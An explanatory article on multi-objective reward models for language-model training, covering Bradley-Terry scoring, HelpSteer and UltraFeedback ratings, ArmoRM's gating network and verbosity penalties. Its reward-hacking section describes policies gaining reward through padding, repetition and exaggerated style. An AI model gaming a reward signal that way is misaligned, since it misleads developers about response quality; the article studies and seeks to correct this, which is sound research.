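# Multi-objective reward models and their biases when ranking language model responses

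## What a reward model does, and why it might give several scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that stands in for human judgement. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several draft responses, or to train a language model towards responses that people like, when asking a person every time would be too slow or expensive. The language model that writes the responses is called the *policy*. Most reward models return only a single number. A multi-objective reward model first scores several named attributes of the response, such as correctness or verbosity, and then combines those scores into one number.

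Reward models learn from comparisons because tone, politeness and harmlessness have no single correct answer for a model to imitate. People also often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. So developers collect preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply, which was more accurate, and also longer and more cautious.

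### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small linear layer that outputs one number. The rest of the model, called the *backbone*, turns the prompt and response into a list of internal features (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). The new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

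Fitting those scores to preference pairs takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the chance the model gave to the response that was chosen. If that response leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction is larger.

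The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change any prediction, so the training data cannot determine the overall level of the scores. Scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model are therefore meaningful only among responses to the same prompt. As Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2*, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

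The labels are also noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on some older preference test sets to between 60% and 70%.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the policy, so it works with almost any language model, but it requires n responses' worth of computing to deliver one.

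Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. The KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) compares the policy with a frozen reference copy from before this stage of training. For a single response, the quantity that training tries to raise is

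$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $r$ is the response's reward, $\pi$ is its probability under the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference. With β at 0.05, a response that has become ten times as probable loses about 0.12 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started, at the price of slower gains in reward.

The two dominant algorithms in the literature are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO limits the size of each update and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. This estimate serves as a baseline, and a response gets credit only for exceeding it. GRPO drops the critic and instead calculates the baseline from the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The critic is typically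 about as large as the policy, and leaving it out roughly halves the memory and computing that training needs, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't require running a reward model during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the policy maximising the penalised objective above is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives an expression in the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so developers can fit the policy directly to preference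 pairs. They can still use a reward model to choose those pairs. Wang, Dong and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, scored them all, and labelled the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected, so a bias in the reward model reaches the policy through these labels.

For mathematics and code, developers increasingly replace the learned reward model with an automatic check of the answer. Liu and colleagues regard these verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since a checker measures little about helpfulness, safety or tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. If that is right, learned reward models are still used for the judgments where errors are hardest to spot.

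### Reward hacking

The score is a proxy, and optimising it can lead to reward hacking. In the sense most relevant to language models, this means that a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of improving. It can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average, because training searches for the highest-scoring responses, and overrated responses are more common among those than among responses in general. The policy also starts to write responses unlike any in the preference data, and nobody has checked the reward model's scores for these. Liu and colleagues list repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style among the symptoms.

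Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1 but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy then scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the second is worth twice as much. Wrong weights can also reverse the ranking. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy counts each as 1, it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (really worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen (worth 3). A multi-objective reward model that adds up weighted attributes can likewise leave out an attribute or give it the wrong weight.

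Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, no proxy is safe in this sense unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is indifferent between all policies. This result is less serious than it sounds, because a proxy counts as unsafe if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

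*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a threshold closer to practice, under which reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. The choice of definition affects which biases count as reward hacking. If a policy's answers become more accurate but also needlessly long, and readers are better off on balance, the policy does not meet this threshold. The padding still counts as reward hacking in the looser sense, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* when they give longer-than-necessary responses as a notable example.

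### Testing a reward model

The most widely used test is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues built from 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately. Its result is the percentage of prompts for which the chosen response scores higher, so random scoring would get 50%.

| Category | Prompts | What the pairs contrast |
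|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good answer and a clearly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A good answer and one that looks good but is subtly worse or off the question |
| Safety | 740 | Proper and improper refusals, including harmless prompts with alarming words |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and faulty mathematics or code |

The overall score averages the four categories equally, which gives a Chat prompt about four times the weight of a typical Reasoning prompt. The original version added a fifth category, drawn from older preference datasets, at half weight. Published scores for the same model can differ just because some include this category and others don't. For example, ArmoRM, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues, is listed at both 89.0 and 90.8.

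A reward model gets the same credit for scoring the better response in a pair higher, whether the margin is small or large. It can also get that credit for a bad reason. If the better response is also the longer one, a model that simply gives longer responses higher scores will rank the pair correctly.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the random baseline to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. A separate group of questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, has several right answers. The score on these depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones, so a model can lose points for arbitrarily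 preferring one right answer to another.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark score predicts how well a reward model works in use. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 responses. The relationship was much less clear for PPO. In training runs with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward model and the policy came from the same family and had similar training prompts. When the reward model was built on a different starting model, results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

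### One number or several

Suppose a reward model correctly ranks the Ramaphosa reply above the Zuma reply. The score does not show why. The model might have responded to the correct name, the greater length or the cautious advice to check a source. The training label does not separate these either, since it records only which reply won. With the backbone held fixed, fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, so any feature that helps predict the choice can receive weight. If better answers in the data tend to be longer, the model will treat length as a sign of quality. This is hard to detect from the weights because there are thousands of features and none is labelled.

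Reducing ratings to pairs also discards information. Some datasets start with absolute ratings, where each response is graded by itself, and developers then convert these into a winner and a loser. Wang and colleagues note in their ArmoRM paper that a pair rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

Their alternative is to predict ratings of named attributes and then combine them. They give the hypothetical example of a high score that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length. This breakdown shows a reader that the model may be biased towards long responses, and the reader can then base the score entirely on helpfulness without retraining the backbone or collecting new comparisons. In an invented case, response A gets 3 for helpfulness and 1 for length, and response B gets 2 and 3. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B wins by 2.6 to 1.8. With all the weight on helpfulness, A wins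 by 3 to 2.

Wang and colleagues give two other arguments for attribute scores in the HelpSteer2 paper. They argue that a model trained to predict verbosity as a separate rating can learn to distinguish it from overall quality, whereas a model trained on pairs may confuse the two. They add that predicted ratings are on a fixed scale, from 0 to 4 in their data, so they can be compared across prompts, unlike Bradley-Terry scores.

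However, an attribute's share of the score can differ from its influence on the ranking, which depends on how much the weighted attribute varies among the responses to a prompt. If every response has the same length, length could supply 60% of each score and have no effect on which response wins.

A larger problem is that the attribute scores are themselves predictions from the same backbone. If the helpfulness score goes up whenever a response gets longer, putting all the weight on helpfulness leaves much of the length bias in place, even though the score is labelled "helpfulness". Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's attribute scores were highly correlated with verbosity.

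## From ratings to attribute heads

An attribute head learns to predict existing ratings, so its quality depends on theirs. ArmoRM and several of NVIDIA's reward models use five attributes from HelpSteer, a dataset NVIDIA released in 2023, each rated from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong et al., 2023) defines correctness as including all the pertinent facts without errors, and coherence as consistency and clarity of expression. Complexity is the depth of expertise needed to write the response, verbosity is the amount of detail, and helpfulness is an overall judgement. Complexity and verbosity describe a response rather than grade it, so a higher score on either isn't necessarily better.

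Rating responses one at a time also saves work. Ten responses to a prompt need ten ratings, but comparing every pair would need 45 judgements.

### How people rated the responses

HelpSteer had one annotator per response. Wang and colleagues required at least three for its successor, HelpSteer2, because early tests suggested that noisy ratings make it harder for the model to learn what earns a high score. The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. More than 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users posted their conversations. The team removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English, since the annotators, about 1,000 people in the United States, had no expertise in judging them. NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of the responses.

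Each HelpSteer2 annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which was meant to make the gap between the ratings more meaningful. The "absolute" ratings therefore already involve some comparison. If the helpfulness ratings for a response differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than 2 points. In total, the team discarded about half of all annotations.

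The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 0 and 4 count sixteen times as much as ratings of 0 and 1.

| Attribute | First collection | After clearer guidelines and checks | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
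| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Some of this rise comes from selection. If a project collects five ratings of a response and keeps only the three closest, agreement goes up even if the raters understand the guidelines no better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect more clearly. It released comparisons that the same project had collected alongside the ratings, and agreement on these was 0.489 before filtering and 0.843 after. The final filter for the ratings used only helpfulness, which may be why it raised agreement on helpfulness by 0.085 and on verbosity by just 0.012.

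The low kappa for coherence probably overstates how far people disagreed. Coherence ratings averaged 3.64 out of 4, and when nearly every response gets a high rating, people often agree by chance, which kappa discounts. This doesn't explain the result for verbosity, where ratings averaged 2.00 and were reasonably spread out. People agreed only moderately about how verbose a response was, even though verbosity sounds like the easiest of the five attributes to judge.

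### Ratings from GPT-4

Human ratings at this standard are expensive, and the main alternative is to have a language model rate the responses. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated all 255,864 responses, twelve times as many as HelpSteer2 contains, from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received a written description of every score level, rated the four responses to a prompt together, and had to give a reason for each rating.

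To check GPT-4's judgement, Cui and colleagues took 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, and asked three students to mark each as a win, a tie or a loss. Random marking would agree a third of the time. GPT-4's labels matched those of individual students 59.7% of the time and the majority verdict 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with each other 54.7% to 58.1% of the time.

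So GPT-4 predicted a student's preference about as well as another student did. But the test covered only overall preference, not whether the honesty ratings track honesty or whether GPT-4 can tell honesty from truthfulness. A single judge also repeats its mistakes, so if GPT-4 overrates long responses, collecting more of its ratings will not average out the error. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models can favour certain lengths and styles. The HelpSteer team decided against using GPT-4's ratings, partly because the model's biases were poorly understood and partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competing models.

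Which kind of rating trains the better reward model seems to depend on the backbone. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained attribute models on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. With Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 gave a RewardBench score of 55.8 and UltraFeedback gave 50.6, which is close to guessing. They cite this result as a reason to prefer human ratings. With the larger Mistral 7B, however, UltraFeedback did better by a wider margin, scoring 76.3 against 66.0 for HelpSteer2.

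### From features to attribute scores

The attribute heads use the backbone's features at the last token of the text, because only there has the backbone processed the whole response. The linear layer has a separate set of weights for each attribute, so it outputs one prediction per attribute. Training minimises the squared difference between predictions and ratings:

$$\min_{\theta, W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\left\lVert W^\top f_\theta(x,y) - r \right\rVert^2$$

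Here $f_\theta(x,y)$ is the list of features for prompt $x$ and response $y$, $W$ is the weight matrix with one column per attribute, and $r$ is the list of ratings. The average is over all rated responses. In HelpSteer2's reward models, $W$ has five columns, and training adjusts the backbone parameters $\theta$ as well as $W$.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues give an example in ArmoRM's model card, using a HelpSteer prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The response is a bare list of nine words that includes "Stunning" twice.

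| Attribute | Human rating | Predicted rating | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 | 0.02 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 | 0.27 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 | 0.49 |

The errors add up to 1.21, mostly from complexity and verbosity. For a list of nine words, the predicted verbosity of 1.30 is arguably more sensible than the human rating of 2.

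Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average rating for responses with the same features. If three people would rate a response 1, 2 and 3, the best prediction is 2. Attribute scores therefore vary less than the ratings behind them. If the features contain no information about an attribute, the best prediction is the overall average for every response, and a head that predicts this has no effect on any ranking.

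### What ratings record and comparisons leave out

Converting ratings into preference pairs discards ties and the size of the gap between ratings. When Wang and colleagues converted the HelpSteer2 training data this way, they had to drop every pair with equal helpfulness ratings, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 pairs.

The conversion loses the overall level too. Two excellent responses rated 4 and 3 give the same label as two poor ones rated 1 and 0, so only regression scores can be compared across prompts. Suppose people rated two responses 3 and 1, and a reward model scores them 8 and 6. The Bradley-Terry penalty depends only on the gap of 2, so it is the same as if the scores had been 3 and 1. The squared error is 50 instead of 0, so training on squared error will pull the scores down. Doing this for every prompt puts all the scores on the annotators' scale.

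HelpSteer2-Preference reports that its best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores between −33.50 and 2.65. Its regression models' scores typically stay between 0 and 4, and a 3 means "mostly helpful". A developer can therefore use a regression model to keep every training example that scores above 3, but can use a Bradley-Terry model only to pick the best response to each prompt. Using a fixed cutoff works only if annotators held every prompt to the same standard. If they rated answers to easy questions more generously, the regression model will also give those answers higher scores.

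Comparisons can capture small differences that a five-point rating scale is too coarse to record. In HelpSteer2, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. They also marked each preference as slight, clear or strong, which restores some of the information about the size of the gap that is lost when a comparison records only the winner.

### ArmoRM's nineteen heads

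ArmoRM extends the same method from five attributes to nineteen. In its first stage, Wang and colleagues merged eight datasets of absolute ratings.

| Dataset | Examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety |
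| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability (all for code) |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Overall score from a model judge |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own; adds to UltraFeedback's instruction-following |

The datasets use different scales, so the team rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. No response has all nineteen ratings. A HelpSteer response has five, and the training loss is computed only on those. Some heads have nearly the same name, such as the two for helpfulness. The team kept these separate because human annotators rated one and GPT-4 rated the other, under different guidelines.

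The backbone is a Llama-3 8B model already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. The team froze its weights, ran every response through it once, saved the features, and fitted the heads by linear regression on a CPU. Because the backbone is frozen, the heads don't affect one another, and adding a twentieth would leave the other nineteen unchanged. In HelpSteer2's reward models, by contrast, training the verbosity head also changes the features that the helpfulness head uses.

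Because the backbone is frozen, the heads can only reweight features it developed for predicting overall preference. If those features mix up detail and quality, a linear layer may not be able to separate them. The labels also have limits. GPT models supplied most of the ratings in UltraFeedback and Prometheus, according to Zhang and colleagues, and these two datasets make up three quarters of the examples. The verbosity head, on which ArmoRM's later correction for length depends, was trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response.

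ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. ArmoRM's second stage, which learns how to combine the attributes, used about a million preference pairs, so the improvement may not be due to the attributes.

### Whether more attributes improve accuracy

UltraFeedback gave an early sign that splitting quality into aspects helps. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of GPT-4's four aspect ratings and another on a single overall rating. Averaged over four sets of human preferences, the first model was 71.0% accurate and the second 69.9%. They note that the gain may have come from rating separate aspects more precisely, or from GPT-4 seeing all four responses together when rating aspects but only one at a time when giving overall ratings.

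The HelpSteer2-Preference experiments are a cleaner test. Wang and colleagues had ratings and comparisons from the same annotators for the same responses, and trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One Bradley-Terry variant, which they call "scaled", multiplies the penalty for each pair by the strength of the preference $m$ (1, 2 or 3):

$$-m \,\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

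where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A strong preference thus changes the model three times as much as a slight one for the same gap in scores.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
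| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

The model trained on helpfulness alone beat the one trained on all five attributes by 0.6 points. Nearly all of this small margin comes from the Chat category, where the 2.2-point difference amounts to about eight prompts. The extra attributes clearly didn't help here, though this result doesn't show that they do harm. One reason may be that helpfulness and correctness ratings are almost interchangeable in HelpSteer2, where their correlation is 0.94. Wang and colleagues add that predicting helpfulness alone is simpler, because the objectives can't conflict and nobody has to choose weights.

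Using both kinds of label did help. Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry training scored about the same, and doing one after the other added roughly a point. Extending the weight change between the two stages by a factor of 1.52 raised the score again, to 94.1. The unscaled Bradley-Terry model scored only 91.5, so recording the strength of a preference mattered more than the choice between ratings and comparisons.

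NVIDIA's next preference dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), dropped separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. For each of its 40,476 samples, annotators instead chose how much better one response was than the other and explained why in a sentence or two. The paper also argues that RewardBench is no longer a useful test of the best reward models, because top scores exceed 95% and some pairs contain giveaways. In the mathematics pairs, for example, the answer appears in a box in the correct solution and after a heading in the faulty one. Both problems make a 0.6-point difference in scores harder to interpret.

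### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Zhang and colleagues make the case for keeping attributes, but as a training aid. Comparisons are plentiful and good attribute ratings are scarce, so a reward model that relies on attribute ratings alone tends to be weak. Their proposal is to give one backbone two sets of outputs. One is a Bradley-Terry head trained on preference pairs, the other a set of attribute heads trained on ratings, and the training loss is the sum of the two:

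$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(w^\top (f_{\text{chosen}} - f_{\text{rejected}})\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W^\top f - r\rVert^2$$

As before, $f$ is the backbone's features, and $w$ is the weights of the Bradley-Terry head. The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets. After training, a developer can rank responses with the Bradley-Terry head, the average of the attribute heads, or both. Each task is supposed to improve the features for the other. Predicting attributes makes the backbone represent several aspects of quality, so it should be harder for a policy to gain reward through just one of them. Predicting preferences trains the features that the attribute heads use on far more data than the ratings alone would provide.

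Zhang and colleagues support this with two theorems. By the first, once training has converged, the average attribute score $\bar r$ of any response is at least $c\,s - \varepsilon$, where $s$ is its Bradley-Terry score and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. This assumes that the attributes, taken together, correlate positively with preference, which seems reasonable. But a higher $s$ raises only the lower bound on $\bar r$, not necessarily $\bar r$ itself, and the bound means little if $\varepsilon$ is large. The average also treats more verbosity and complexity as always better.

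By the second theorem, joint training with enough data gives a smaller prediction error than training either head alone, because both kinds of label carry information about the same backbone weights. The proof assumes that errors in the labels are random noise. If annotators systematically overrate long responses, more information about their ratings doesn't bring the model's scores any closer to true quality.

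The attribute heads improved the most in the experiments. With Mistral 7B, adding 40,000 preference pairs to HelpSteer2 raised the RewardBench score of the averaged attribute heads from 66.0 to 79.9. With Llama-3.1 8B and a learned weighting of the attributes, joint training matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 using 20,000 rated responses, compared with ArmoRM's 585,400.

The effect of attributes on the Bradley-Terry head is the more relevant comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 2B models on held-out pairs from their main training source, Unified-Feedback, and on two datasets from other sources, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly. GRM is a competing method that keeps training the backbone to generate text while it learns to score.

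| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Bradley-Terry only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | Joint training | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Bradley-Terry only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
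| 40,000 | GRM | 71.3 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| 40,000 | Joint training | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

On HHH-Alignment, the joint model scores almost 10 points higher than plain Bradley-Terry training with 400,000 pairs. On MT-Bench the gain is only about 2 points, and the joint model ties with GRM and scores slightly below the ensemble. Its training data also included HelpSteer2 responses that the other models were not trained on, so some of its lead may come from the extra data.

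A smaller experiment addresses that objection. Using Llama-3.2 3B, Zhang and colleagues kept only those HelpSteer2 responses that were already among the preference pairs, so the joint model got additional labels but no additional text. Its RewardBench score rose from 65.8 to 69.6, which is the best evidence that the ratings themselves help. This is consistent with the HelpSteer2-Preference result, where adding comparisons to helpfulness ratings also improved the model. But none of these comparisons includes a joint model that predicts helpfulness alone, so it is unclear whether five attributes are better than one.

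Zhang and colleagues also tested how policies change when optimised against each reward model. They trained the reward models on one set of prompts, then ran PPO on prompts from another, without the usual KL penalty. They used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as a proxy for true quality. With Gemma 2B, the policy trained with the joint model reached higher quality scores than those trained with the other reward models. Training with the plain Bradley-Terry model raised only complexity and verbosity, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Training with the joint model raised all five, although these measurements come from the joint model's own attribute heads. With the stronger Mistral 7B, the plain model showed no clear reward hacking in this setting, but the joint model still did better.

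In a final comparison, GPT-4o preferred the joint model's policy to the plain Bradley-Terry model's policy in 71% to 76% of 500 prompts. GPT-4o's instructions listed "level of detail" as a rating criterion alongside helpfulness and harmlessness, so a policy could have won some of these comparisons by writing more.

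## How attribute scores become one ranking

Attribute heads give each response a list of scores, but best-of-n, DPO and PPO all require a way to tell which response is better overall. If one response is more helpful and the other more correct, someone has to decide how much a point of each should count. Developers have used fixed weights, weights that change with the prompt, and weights derived from statistics of the ratings. Since 2025, many have also replaced the fixed list of attributes with criteria written for each prompt.

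### Fixed weights

The simplest method multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues trained policies with this formula:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

Suppose response A gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence, and response B gets 4, 3 and 4. A scores 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 6.95, and B scores 2.6 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 6.80. A ranks higher because each point of correctness adds 0.8 to the total, while each point of helpfulness adds 0.65. These weights are the same for every prompt, so correctness gets no more weight in a question about a drug dose than in a request for a poem.

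Wang and colleagues picked these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. To report scores on RewardBench itself, they searched for weights on all five attributes.

| Reward model and use | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, training policies | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 70B, RewardBench | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
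| 340B, RewardBench | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

An attribute's weight is a poor guide to how much the attribute matters. Helpfulness has more than twice the weight in the 70B model that it has in the 340B model, although both models learned from the same ratings. This is probably because helpfulness and correctness ratings are almost interchangeable, so a search for weights can shift weight between them without changing many rankings. An attribute's effect also depends on how much its scores vary. Coherence has 24% of the total weight in the training formula, but its ratings vary only about half as much as the others. A one-standard-deviation change in coherence moves the total by 0.29, compared with 1.02 for correctness.

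With the 70B benchmark weights, one extra point of verbosity lowers a response's score by 0.40, but one extra point of both verbosity and complexity raises it by 0.15. The training formula includes neither verbosity nor complexity, so nothing in it corrects the score if the helpfulness head overrates long responses.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *ENCORE* that searching for weights on a benchmark risks data leakage, meaning that the test data influence the model being tested. Five weights are too few to fit 2,985 prompts individually, so the effect is probably small. Still, the HelpSteer2 models' RewardBench scores (88.8 and 92.0) come from weights tuned on RewardBench itself, so a difference of about a point from another model may not mean much.

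### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM sets its weights separately for each prompt. Wang and colleagues argue in the ArmoRM paper that fixed weights are too rigid. For example, safety should count heavily when a prompt might draw out a harmful response, but little for a mathematics problem.

The weights come from a gating network, a small neural network whose input is the backbone's features at the last token of the prompt. The backbone computes these features anyway on its way to the response, so they cost nothing extra. They pass through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, which produce one number $z_i$ for each of the nineteen attributes. A softmax then turns these numbers into weights:

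$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. With three attributes, outputs of 2, 1 and 0 would become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The response's score $R$ is the sum of its attribute scores, each multiplied by its weight. The gating network reads only the prompt, so all responses to that prompt get the same weights, and a policy can't change them by what it writes.

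The team trained the gating network on preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They kept the backbone and the attribute heads frozen, so this stage could change how much helpfulness counts but not the helpfulness score itself. The only other parameter they trained was a scaling factor β:

$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

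The scaling is necessary because the attribute ratings lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps between scores are small. Without it, a lead of 0.05 would give the higher-scoring response only a 51% chance of being chosen. At the starting value of β = 100, the same lead gives it a 99% chance. The scaling changes these probabilities but doesn't affect the ranking.

The gating network can also learn a length bias from these pairs. If the annotators tended to choose longer responses, training can increase the weight on attributes whose scores rise with length.

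### Subtracting verbosity

Softmax weights can't be negative, so the gating network can give verbosity almost no weight but can't penalise it. Ignoring verbosity would not be enough, because most of the other attribute scores also rise with it. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from every attribute before the weights apply:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

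The team chose a separate multiple $\lambda_i$ for each attribute so that the adjusted scores have zero Spearman rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Spearman's correlation replaces every score with its rank and measures how far the two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way. Increasing $\lambda_i$ from zero lowers the correlation until it reaches zero at the chosen value.

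For the Pearson correlation, $\lambda_i$ is the attribute's correlation with verbosity multiplied by the attribute's standard deviation and divided by verbosity's. If helpfulness had a standard deviation of 0.10, verbosity had one of 0.15, and their correlation was 0.6, $\lambda_i$ would be 0.6 × 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.4. An attribute that rises steeply with verbosity therefore gets a large penalty, and one that is uncorrelated with it gets none.

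In the following invented case, helpfulness and correctness each have a weight of 0.5, and both have the same penalty.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

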